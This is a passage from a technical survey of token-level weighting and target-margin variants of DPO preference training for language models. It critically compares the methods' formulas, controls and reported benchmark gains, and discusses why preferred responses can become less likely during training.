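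The DPO baseline was tuned over three values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). Masking raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gains on Arena-Hard were 1.3 and 1.6 points, respectively.

However, the result is sensitive to the cutoff. On the Llama model, masking about 25 types gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both below plain DPO. A mask of 50 random types scored 50.2%, almost the same as DPO, but this is a weak control because 50 types drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 128,000 would normally cover a tiny share of the text. It doesn't show the effect of removing a random third of the tokens from the score.

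### Protecting useful tokens in bad answers

A rejected response usually contains correct facts and sensible formatting along with its faults, and DPO pushes all of it down. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, try to reduce this damage by changing only the weights of rejected tokens. For each rejected token they compute the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make it more likely. They compare this with the corresponding direction for the preferred response, and with the average direction for all preferred responses in the dataset. The larger of the two dot products is the token's alignment $s_t$, and

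$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A token gets a smaller penalty when its gradient points the same way as the preferred text's gradient. For example, in one rejected chemistry answer that wrongly calls two oxides basic, the word "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong.

Every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, because the fraction in the formula stays between −1 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues describe weights as lying between 0 and 1, with conflicting tokens close to 1, but even the most harmful token loses more than a quarter of its usual penalty. The heaviest token in a response counts at most 2.7 times as much as the lightest.

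They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 pairs and averaged the results of 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. In the main comparison, their method of gradient weights scored 41.99 and DPO scored 41.02, but their method used a learning rate five times as high. A second experiment used the same learning rate for both and varied $\beta$. DPO did best around $\beta=0.02$ and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. The gradient weights gave their best result at 0.002, and that result beat every DPO run.

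This paper also has the most useful controls. At $\beta=0.002$, the researchers replaced the gradient weights with either a constant equal to their mean or random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Mean of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 47.82 | 75.35 | 76.63 |
| Constant, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 | 76.71 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 76.61 |

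Choosing the right tokens raises the average score by 2.1 points over the constant weight. More than half of that gain comes from HumanEval+, and the three versions score about the same on mathematics. Computing the weights takes about 63 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 40 needed for one training run.

### Equal coefficients don't mean equal credit

Defenders of DPO can reply that the complaint confuses a token's coefficient with its contribution. At DPO's optimum, each token's log-ratio already equals the change in expected reward that the token brings, in units of $\beta$. In the two-letter example where only matching letters earn a reward, both letters have a coefficient of 1, but the second accounts for all of the change in expected reward, so giving it extra weight would count its importance twice.

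SePO depends on DPO giving tokens different amounts of credit, because it uses a DPO model's log-ratios to find the important ones. Saini and colleagues also concede that equal coefficients don't imply equal influence on training.

Tokens also differ in the size of their gradients. Dutulescu and colleagues note that when a token has probability $p$, the absolute values of the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the network's raw outputs sum to $2(1-p)$. The sum is 0.02 when $p$ is 0.99 and 1.4 when $p$ is 0.3. Predictable filler tokens therefore already have little direct effect on those outputs during training.

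The reply is correct about the ideal model, but the Canberra numbers come from partway through training. Suppose a response has 300 ordinary tokens whose log-ratios should be zero, and each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sum of these errors has a standard deviation of 0.87, about as large as the 0.9 that "Canberra" contributes. Giving the ordinary tokens a weight of 0.1 reduces that standard deviation to 0.09. This is the best argument for unequal weights, but it depends on guessing correctly which tokens are ordinary.

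### What the weights do to the ideal model

If training could fit the preferences perfectly, a larger weight on a token would make the model change that token's probability less. In the example with matching letters, people prefer AA to AB 73% of the time, and DPO's ideal model writes a second A after the first with a probability of 0.731. If the second letter's log-ratio is multiplied by 2, a smaller change in probability produces the same margin, and the ideal probability falls to 0.62. With a weight of 0.1, the probability has to rise to 0.99995 to match the same mild preference.

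In effect, each token has its own regularisation coefficient, $\beta w_t$. Huang and colleagues defend this, arguing that important tokens are most at risk of over-optimisation. Early in training, though, a larger weight has the opposite effect, because it increases the token's gradient. Since most of these methods make a single pass over the data, the early effect may well be the one that matters in practice.

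The derivation of DPO no longer applies either. Dutulescu and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted score is a surrogate, not the exact reward behind a KL-penalised optimum. Huang and colleagues find that the exact optimum of their weighted objective has no tractable formula, so they prove a bound on the total variation distance between it and their approximate solution. That distance can't exceed 1, but the bound comes to about 68 with a token weighted about 33 times the average, responses of 360 tokens and every token log-ratio within 0.1 of zero. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for weights as uneven as theirs.

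Most of these weights also can't be computed for a single new response, whereas a DPO model can score any response on its own. The weights in TIS-DPO and SePO depend on whether the response won or lost, gradient weights apply only to rejected responses, and the attention weights depend on the other response in the pair. The weighted score therefore isn't a reward for a response, though this matters little to someone who only wants a better chatbot.

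Frequency masking avoids this problem because a token's weight depends only on its type, but it can hide some differences between answers. Saini and colleagues audited three tokenizers and found that Llama 3's mask includes the digits 1, 2 and 3 and the end-of-text token. Suppose two answers are identical except that the correct one ends in 2 and the wrong one ends in 3. With that mask, the margin is always zero, so the pair produces no gradient.

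### Data, optimisation or β

Later papers have re-run several of the earlier methods, and the results are less impressive than the original claims. The first three rows below show averages over standard benchmarks, and the others show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Method | Re-run by | Starting model | DPO | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 59.30 | 59.66 |
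| TIS-DPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 66.24 | 66.82 |
| TIS-DPO | Dutulescu and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B | 41.02 | 41.34 |
| SePO | Saini and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 49.72 | 50.60 |
| SePO | Saini and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 50.43 | 50.70 |
| OTPO | Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on chat | 22.88 | 24.24 |
| OTPO | Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.02 | 51.26 |

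The weighted method scores higher in every row, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so these gains may be underestimates. Still, gains this small could come from something other than better credit for individual tokens.

One possible explanation is a change in the effective $\beta$. Frequency masking removes a third of the tokens from the score, so the log-probabilities of the rest must change more to reach the same margin, much as they would with a smaller $\beta$. In the tests by Saini and colleagues, DPO did best with a $\beta$ of 0.01, the smallest they tried, so a smaller value might have closed part of the gap. The attention method keeps the average weight at 1, which rules out this simple version of the effect but not differences from separate tuning.

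For the gradient weights, a smaller $\beta$ can't be the explanation, because DPO itself collapses when $\beta$ is that small. The control with a constant weight points to another cause. If $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the ordinary summed log-ratios of the two responses, the margin with a constant weight of 0.489 on the rejected one is

$$\beta\,(R_w-0.489R_l)=0.489\beta\,(R_w-R_l)+0.511\beta R_w$$

The first term is DPO's margin with $\beta$ roughly halved. The second rewards making the preferred response more likely than it was under the reference model, regardless of how the rejected response's probability changes. Text that appears at the start of both responses no longer cancels, so training raises its probability. The constant weight is the same for every token, yet it recovers most of the performance DPO loses at $\beta=0.002$. Most of the stability therefore comes from treating the two responses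 unequally, and the choice of tokens adds a smaller gain.

It is harder to say whether weights help by reducing noise from limited data. If they do, the advantage of weighted methods over DPO should shrink as the number of training pairs grows. Saini and colleagues and Dutulescu and colleagues each compared their methods on training sets of only one size, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

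### A preference at every token

Nguyen and colleagues think that reweighting doesn't go far enough. In their view, earlier token-level methods, including TIS-DPO, still fit a single preference between whole responses and only redistribute it among the tokens. *TokenRatio* instead assumes a Bradley-Terry preference at each position $t$:

$$P(y_{w,t}\succ y_{l,t})=\sigma\big(S(x,y_{w,<t},y_{w,t})-S(x,y_{l,<t},y_{l,t})\big)$$

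The score $S$ measures how good the token is as a continuation of its own response so far. The two tokens usually follow different texts, so the constants that cancel in DPO don't cancel here. One version of the method trains a small extra network to estimate the difference between these constants, and the other estimates a correction from KL divergences. The aim is a model that makes the best choice at every point in a response.

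The labels still apply only to whole responses, so the method must assume that each token of the preferred response is better than the token in the same position of the rejected one. The loss stops at the end of the shorter response. For the Canberra pair, it compares "It" with "That", "is" with "is", "Canberra" with "a", and a full stop with "good". "Sydney" is the ninth token of its response, so the loss never reaches it. *TokenRatio* also multiplies the probabilities from each position. If all four positions are ties, each answer has only a 1/16 probability of being preferred, when it should have 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as a surrogate and expect the comparisons to work because each one takes the preceding text into account.

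The results are better than these objections suggest. On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the better version of *TokenRatio*'s method averaged 60.95 with Mistral 7B, against 59.30 for DPO, and 70.50 with Llama 3 8B, against 66.24. A whole-response method with the same family of loss functions did worse than DPO on both models, so the shape of the loss doesn't explain the gain. But *TokenRatio*'s method also averages over positions and compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. SamPO corrects for length in a similar way without assuming any preference between individual tokens, and the paper's main comparison doesn't include it.

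## The case for target margins that state how much better a response is

Another criticism of DPO is that its labels record which response someone preferred but not how strongly. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with advice on relieving work stress. In one pair, weekend hiking (reward 0.9) is preferred to stretching during breaks (0.8). In another, talking to friends and family (0.8) is preferred to getting drunk (0.1). DPO receives the same label for both pairs. If the model achieves the same margin on both, their losses and gradient weights are also the same.

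A target margin can supply the missing information if it increases with the difference in quality between the two responses. Researchers have taken these targets from human ratings, reward models and the model being trained. They disagree about whether a slight preference should count for less or more than a strong one.

### What a target margin does to a pair

Adding a target margin $\gamma$ changes a pair's loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$, and its gradient weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(\gamma-m)$. The Canberra pair has $m=-0.3$, so a target of 0.5 raises its loss from 0.85 to 1.17 and its gradient weight from 0.57 to 0.69. The update to each token grows by 20%, including the updates to the words in "That is a good question". For a pair with a large positive $m$, the increase approaches 65% (a factor of $e^{0.5}$), so a target margin gives the largest proportional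 increase to pairs that DPO has nearly stopped training on.

If a pair always has the same label, the target only changes how hard training pushes that pair relative to other pairs. Because all pairs share the same parameters, this can lead to a different model, but it can't fix a faulty score. If two answers differ only in a digit that frequency masking removes, a target of 0.5 raises the loss from 0.69 to 0.97, but the gradient remains zero.

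The target also makes the model exaggerate the majority's preference when people disagree about a pair. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B, and the labels reflect this. DPO's average loss over both labels is lowest at an achieved margin of 1, where the model also predicts 73%. If the loss requires an extra lead of 0.5 for whichever response is labelled better, the minimum moves to a margin of 1.28, where the model predicts 78%.

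### Strength ratings from people

The most direct way to learn how much better one response is than another is to ask the person who compared them. Meta did this for Llama 2 and used the ratings as target margins when it trained the reward models. Annotators could rate the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered being unsure), according to *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024).

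There is more than one way to use such ratings. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that an earlier paper, HelpSteer2-Preference, studied both subtracting the strength $k$ from the margin and multiplying the loss by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(m-k),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}}=-k\log\sigma(m)$$

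The table shows the resulting gradient weights for strengths of 1 to 3, first for a tied pair and then for one in which the preferred response leads by 3.

| Strength | Subtracted, $m=0$ | Multiplied, $m=0$ | Subtracted, $m=3$ | Multiplied, $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

At the start of training, when both responses in every pair score the same, subtracting the preference strength barely distinguishes a strong preference from a slight one. Later, strongly preferred responses still receive a substantial push, while slightly preferred ones don't. Multiplying the loss by the strength instead keeps the ratio between the two pushes at three to one throughout training.

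Either method is useful only if the ratings are meaningful. Khorasani and colleagues checked this on HelpSteer3, a later dataset in which several annotators judge each pair. They held out one annotator's judgement and looked at cases where all the others preferred the same response. When the others' average strength was at most 1.5, the held-out annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When it was higher, the agreement was 100%, over 3,929 judgements. Stronger ratings go with more reliable labels, but the difference is under 4 percentage points, and the check leaves out pairs on which the other annotators disagreed. It also doesn't show that the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equally large, as a margin of $k$ assumes.

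### A scorer's gap as the target

When there are no strength ratings, a scorer can supply a number for each response. The method of Amini and colleagues, ODPO, sets the target from the gap between the two scores:

$$\gamma=\alpha f\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the size of the effect. Amini and colleagues mostly use $\alpha=1$ and take the logarithm of the gap. Writing $d$ for the gap, the loss then simplifies to

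$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m-\log d)=\log\big(1+d\,e^{-m}\big)$$

The target is negative whenever $d$ is below 1, and as $d$ approaches zero, so does the loss, whatever the achieved margin. In Amini and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, a sentiment classifier gives negative reviews a reward between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones a reward between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with opposite sentiments are therefore at least 1 apart, and two with the same sentiment are at most 0.5 apart. At the start of training, a pair with a gap of 1.9 has a gradient weight of 0.66, and a pair with a gap of 0.1 has a weight of 0.09. Amini and colleagues present ODPO as requiring a larger margin when the preferred response is better by more, but here it works largely by giving little weight to pairs whose responses are nearly equal.

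In the first experiment, GPT-2 Large was trained with ODPO and with DPO at many values of $\beta$. Each trained model was measured by the average reward of its reviews and its KL divergence from the starting model. A model was on the frontier if no other model had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. ODPO produced all of the frontier models with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs and 66% of them with 7,500. In a second experiment, on reducing toxic language, ODPO produced all of the frontier models with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% of them with 10,000. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO nearly halved toxicity, while DPO hardly changed it.

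These conditions are close to ideal for a target margin, because the same known reward function supplies the labels and the gaps and then measures success. The gaps contain no human error, and ODPO has more information than DPO about the reward function used for evaluation.

The third experiment used human ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. When two summaries are rated one point apart, the target margin is $\log 1=0$, so ODPO treats them exactly as DPO does. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODPO's summaries beat DPO's in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of comparisons at five levels of randomness in generation. Each figure comes from 100 posts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly better than a tie. Against human-written summaries, ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO at all five levels, and the difference was significant at two.

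The choice of $f$ also mattered. With the logarithm, models trained on film reviews reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, but they needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward with the unscaled gap.

Amini and colleagues also interpret the loss probabilistically. If each reward has random noise of a certain kind, $\sigma(m)$ is the chance that the preferred response has the higher noisy reward, and $\sigma(m-\gamma)$ is the chance that it leads by more than $\gamma$. Khorasani and colleagues point out that $\sigma(m-\gamma)$ isn't the probability of a label. For a tied pair and a target of 1, each response has a 27% chance of leading by more than 1, and there is a 46% chance that neither does. The loss therefore no longer fits the labels' probabilities, which is why the target above turned a 73% preference into 78%.

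### A target that training can overshoot

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, start from another flaw in the ordinary loss. It treats each label as certain, and a model can predict a preference with a probability of 1 only if the achieved margin is infinite. They replace this certainty with a probability based on the difference in quality $d$ and a scaling constant $\kappa$:

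$$p=\sigma(\kappa d),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

In MMPO, the gradient weight is $p-\sigma(m)$. It reaches zero at $m=\kappa d$ and becomes negative beyond that point, so training reduces $m$ when it is too large. MMPO therefore moves $m$ toward $\kappa d$, whereas training with a target margin keeps increasing $m$ even after it passes the target.

The same number can have opposite effects in the two losses. In MMPO, setting $\kappa d=0.5$ for the Canberra pair gives a target probability of 0.62 and a gradient weight of 0.20, compared with 0.57 in DPO. Adding a target margin of 0.5 to DPO raises the weight to 0.69. In MMPO, 0.5 means a slight preference that needs only a small lead, while the other loss already pushes the lead wider and a margin of 0.5 strengthens that push.

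Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on two sources of quality scores. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10. In SHP, a collection of Reddit answers, the scores come from users' votes. The table shows MT-Bench scores for two sizes of Gemma.

| Model | Training data | Starting model | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B | SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
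| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B | SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are tiny with GPT-4's ratings but much larger with Reddit votes, where the 7-billion-parameter model got worse with DPO and better with MMPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, which would make it more harmful to treat each label as certain. Their sample of SHP also deliberately included pairs with small differences in votes, where a soft target differs most from DPO.

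They also used the models trained on UltraFeedback as implicit reward models. On RewardBench, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 73.0 to 75.6%. It gained 6.0 points on reasoning and 9.4 on pairs from older preference datasets, but its accuracy on safety fell from 73.7 to 71.1%. Information about preference strength can't change the form of the score, which is still a sum over tokens, but it can make the score more accurate.

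### One constant for every pair, or margins from the model itself

SimPO uses the same target margin for every pair, so the target can't reflect how much better one response is than the other. The margin is the same for preferring hiking to stretching as for preferring friends to drinking. When Khorasani and colleagues tuned SimPO for their own comparison, they chose a coefficient of 2.5 and a target of 1.375. To reach that target, the preferred response's average log-probability per token must be 0.55 higher than the other response's, which means its token probabilities must be about 1.7 times as high on (geometric) average.

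Sun and colleagues keep this constant as a baseline but redistribute it among pairs during training. Their method, $\gamma$-PO, chooses the targets by solving a small problem over a group of pairs:

$$\min_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\sigma(m_i-\gamma_i)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}),\qquad p_i=\frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j\gamma_j}$$

Lowering the target reduces the first term more for a pair that is below its target than for one that is above it. The solution therefore moves some of the target margin from pairs with small or negative achieved margins to pairs with large ones. The KL term, with strength $\tau$, keeps the targets from becoming too unequal.

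The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with $\gamma$-PO | SimPO | SimPO with $\gamma$-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.5 | 23.8 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 67.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 32.3 | 34.4 | 33.3 | 39.0 |

The adaptive targets do better in every comparison, but most of the gains are between 1 and 3 points, and the raw win rates have standard errors of roughly 1.4 points. Gains on Arena-Hard range from 0.4 to 14.1 points. Adjusting the targets adds less than 1% to training time.

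Sun and colleagues believe that small margins indicate ambiguous or mislabelled pairs. To test this, they reversed some of the training labels at random and trained Mistral with SimPO. Adaptive targets raised the average over AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard from 24.9 to 26.3 with 10% of the labels reversed, and from 23.1 to 24.7 with 20% reversed. These gains of 1.4 and 1.6 points are smaller than the 2.1-point gain on the original labels, so the test doesn't show that adaptive targets are especially good at handling reversed labels.

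The idea has a weakness when the score itself is wrong. The sum over tokens gives the Canberra pair a negative achieved margin, even though the factual error is clear. $\gamma$-PO treats that margin as a sign of an ambiguous preference and lowers the pair's target, so the pair has less effect on training. The targets come from the same scores they are supposed to improve, so they can't provide an independent judgement of how much better a response is.

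Sun and colleagues justify the method by comparing it to label smoothing, which assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong. They set the two losses equal and solve for $\varepsilon$, but their formula gives a negative fraction for the pairs that matter. With a baseline target of 0.5 and an achieved margin of 1, for example, lowering the target to 0.4 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about −3%. Comparing gradients supports the analogy better, since lowering the target and smoothing the label both weaken the gradient that widens a pair's margin.

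### Should slight preferences count for more?

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, makes the opposite assumption about pairs with a small gap, treating them as the most informative examples. His method, MADPO, builds on $\beta$-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of pairs. Work on $\beta$-DPO had found that a high $\beta$ works best for pairs with a large gap, because it prevents overfitting, and that a low $\beta$ works best for pairs with a small gap.

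MADPO first trains a reward model. If $h$ is the reward model's gap between the preferred and the rejected response, the pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

$$w(h)=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},\qquad c=c_{\min}+\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}$$

The coefficient $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold $\tau$ and below 1 for larger ones. When the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one ($h\le-\tau$), the weight is set to 1, because the formula could otherwise give such pairs very large weights.

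A weight can act as a target margin only if both labels occur for the same pair. Suppose the labels follow the reward model, so that a pair with a gap of 1 gets the expected label with probability $\sigma(1)$ and the reverse label with probability $\sigma(-1)$. With $c=2$, the weights change these probabilities to $\sigma(2)$ and $\sigma(-2)$, which raises the best achieved margin from 1 to 2. Most preference data has only one label per pair, and then the only effect is a weight of 1.20.

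For any positive gap, the weight lies between 0.5 and 2 and approaches 1 as the gap approaches zero, so with single labels the subtlest preferences get almost no amplification. The cutoff also removes most of the intended damping of large gaps. For a gap of 4 and $c=0.5$, the formula's target margin is 2, but the reverse label falls below the cutoff and keeps a weight of 1, so the best margin is 3.9, close to the original 4.

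This fits Rho's ablation, in which amplifying small gaps produced most of the gain and damping large ones helped mainly when the model always chose the most probable token. In tests on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, MADPO beat $\beta$-DPO, the strongest competitor, by about 5% at standard levels of randomness and by 11.3% at a high level. The results come from a single task.

Rho, and Sun and colleagues, treat the same pairs in opposite ways, and both report improvements. A small gap can mean that two responses are nearly equal, that the label is wrong, or that the scorer has missed a real difference, and the gap alone doesn't show which. The right treatment may therefore depend on the dataset and the scorer.

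### Margins when some prompts are noisier than others

Khorasani and colleagues try to separate the strength of a preference from its uncertainty. A vague prompt can produce inconsistent judgements even when one response is better. They therefore give each prompt a noise scale $q$, which is large where judgements are less predictable, and consider two places to put the target margin $\tau k$:

$$\frac{m}{q}-\tau k\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{m-\tau k}{q}$$

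The loss applies $-\log\sigma$ to either expression. In the first version, noisier prompts require a larger margin, because $m$ must exceed $\tau k q$. In the second, the required margin is always $\tau k$, and $q$ only changes how sharply the loss changes around that value. If $m=3$, $\tau k=2$ and $q=2$, the first expression is −0.5 and the second is 0.5, so the pair meets the target only in the second version.

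Ordinary preference labels can't reveal $q$, since doubling all rewards and the noise leaves every choice probability the same. Known margins can, under a condition that Khorasani and colleagues prove to be necessary and sufficient for the second version. The scale is identifiable from the comparison scores unless one can attach a number $v$ to each response such that every margin is a difference between two of these numbers:

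$$\tau k=v(y_w)-v(y_l)\quad\text{for every comparison}$$

Take three responses, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them all, and $q$ remains unknown. If all three margins are 1, no such numbers exist. Adding the first two comparison scores and subtracting the third then cancels the unknown rewards:

$$\frac{(r_A-r_B-1)+(r_B-r_C-1)-(r_A-r_C-1)}{q}=-\frac1q$$

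Perfectly consistent ratings therefore say nothing about the noise. They act as an additional reward, much like the length penalty of Park and colleagues.

In practice the condition almost never holds. If comparisons of a response with itself are excluded, it holds for none of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3, because most prompts have only one pair of responses. The comparison scores that the theorem requires also can't be determined from the labels.

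Khorasani and colleagues estimate the scale differently. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each model then scores the pairs in the group it hasn't seen. A small network learns to predict $q$ from the prompt, within limits of 0.5 and 2. It predicts a larger $q$ where achieved margins tend to fall short of their targets and a smaller one where they tend to exceed them. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that this recovers the annotators' uncertainty. When they tried to predict from the prompt how much annotators' ratings would vary, the correlation was only 0.015.

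Response length can also distort the estimate. Suppose two prompts have the same target of 2, and every pair would meet it exactly if all responses had 200 tokens. At the first prompt, the two responses in each pair both have 100 tokens or both have 300. At the second, they both have 150 or both have 250. The average length is the same, but the summed margins are 1 or 3 at the first prompt and 1.5 or 2.5 at the second. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in a construction of this kind, fitting the scale to sums gives the first prompt a larger $q$. With averaged scores, all the margins are 2 and both prompts get the same scale. The proof covers a deliberately simple case and doesn't establish how common the distortion is in real data.

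### How much of the gain comes from the margin

The full method of Khorasani and colleagues combines an averaged score, a strength margin and a learned scale in the second position. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HelpSteer3 and ran the other methods on the same data. The first column of results shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, judged by GPT-4.1. The second shows how often each model beat DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts according to a reward model, without a length correction. Both are in percent.

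| Method | AlpacaEval | Wins over DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.39 | 50.00 |
| Sum, strength margin | 15.72 | 54.75 |
| Sum, strength margin, learned scale | 16.98 | 55.81 |
| Average, strength margin | 17.83 | 56.56 |
| Average, strength margin, learned scale | 21.62 | 65.31 |
| SimPO | 15.30 | 58.94 |
| ODPO | 17.29 | 52.81 |
| MMPO | 13.71 | 45.75 |
| DPO with $\gamma$-PO | 14.80 | 49.81 |

The full method beats DPO by 5.23 points on AlpacaEval. Adding the strength margin to DPO lowers the score by 0.67 points, averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them then raises it by 2.11, and learning the scale adds another 3.79. The margin alone does better on the HelpSteer3 prompts, where the 95% interval for its win rate against DPO is 51.4% to 58.2%, but the interval for the average difference in reward includes zero. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the margin alone won 50.6%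 of the time, practically a tie.

On this evidence, the strength margin adds little on its own. It might add more when combined with the learned scale, because that scale depends on how far each pair falls from its target. No run combined the averaged, reference-based score with a target of zero, so the experiment can't show what the margin adds once the score is an average. Each main result also comes from a single training run.

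The rows for rival methods also call for caution. Khorasani and colleagues tuned the rivals on the smaller model and didn't retune them exhaustively. Their ODPO uses a target of $0.75k$, without the logarithm that Amini and colleagues found important. Their MMPO gives even the slightest preference a target probability of 0.90, close to DPO's target of 1, and their $\gamma$-PO starts from a base margin of only 0.02. Still, none of the three reproduces a clear success from its original paper, and two do worse than DPO on both tests.

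### Noisy ratings, borrowed errors and extra tuning

Rating how much better an answer is takes more judgment than choosing the better one. Two annotators may agree on which answer is better but use "slightly" and "significantly" differently, and the loss treats that difference in habit as a difference in quality. Reddit votes have a further problem because they also depend on how many people saw an answer. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that many datasets have no strength information.

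Taking the gap from a reward model avoids the cost of ratings, but the model's mistakes carry over into the target margin. The chat-trained reward models of Razin and colleagues, for example, gave large gaps on mathematics that were almost unrelated to correctness. A target margin based on such gaps would have the strongest effect on pairs chosen almost at random. DPO with plain labels avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward model's gaps.

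Each method also adds settings that developers have to tune. Gemma's performance with $\gamma$-PO rose until $\tau$ reached 20 and then fell. MADPO needs four constants and a trained reward model. Khorasani and colleagues tested three sizes of their strength margin on HelpSteer2, using a summed score and a learned scale. Multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 gave win rates over DPO of 54.5%, 60.3% and 54.2%. With 224 prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the apparent peak at 1 may be partly chance. The learned scale also requires five more training runs for its auxiliary models.

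Meta removed the margin term from its reward-model loss when it moved from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

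## Whether a wider margin makes good responses more likely

A target margin requires a larger difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, but that difference can grow while both scores fall. This can happen with DPO, SimPO and the losses with target margins. A low loss means that the preferred response has gained relative to the rejected one, which doesn't guarantee that the model has become more likely to write the preferred response.

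### The same margin from a rise or a fall

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22, training starts from this model, and $\beta=1$. Training lowers the log-probabilities to −25 and −35. The summed scores are then −5 and −13, so the margin is 8 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.0003. But the preferred response has become about 148 ($e^5$) times less likely. Raising the preferred response to −12 and leaving the rejected one at −22 would have given the same margin and loss.

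Although the response becomes 148 times less likely, this frees almost no probability in absolute terms, because a log-probability of −20 is about two in a billion. If the response has 250 tokens, each becomes only 2% less likely on average. Whether this does harm depends on which tokens become more likely in their place.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, report the same pattern in a real model, GPT-2 Medium, which they trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6. Developers normally use far fewer passes, but *ACPO* (2026) finds a similar decline in models that work with images, where the preferred response's score rises briefly under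 DPO and then drops.

### Two responses, one set of parameters

A DPO update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down by the same factor, but both pushes act on the same parameters, so each also moves the other response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. (They are not the group that scored mathematical steps with partial sums.) If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small step changes them by

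$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The squared lengths come from each response's own push, and the dot product is the spillover from the other one. Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows the margin. The preferred response becomes more likely only if the dot product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$.

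Suppose the squared lengths are 10 for the preferred response and 28 for the rejected one, and the dot product is 15. The log-probabilities then change by $-5C$ and $-13C$, in the same proportion as in the opening example. With the squared lengths swapped, both log-probabilities rise, by $13C$ and $5C$. Yuan and colleagues saw both patterns on the Reddit summaries, where the two log-probabilities tended to rise together in Mistral 7B and fall together in Llama 3 8B. A joint rise is also a problem if the aim was to make a harmful response less likely.

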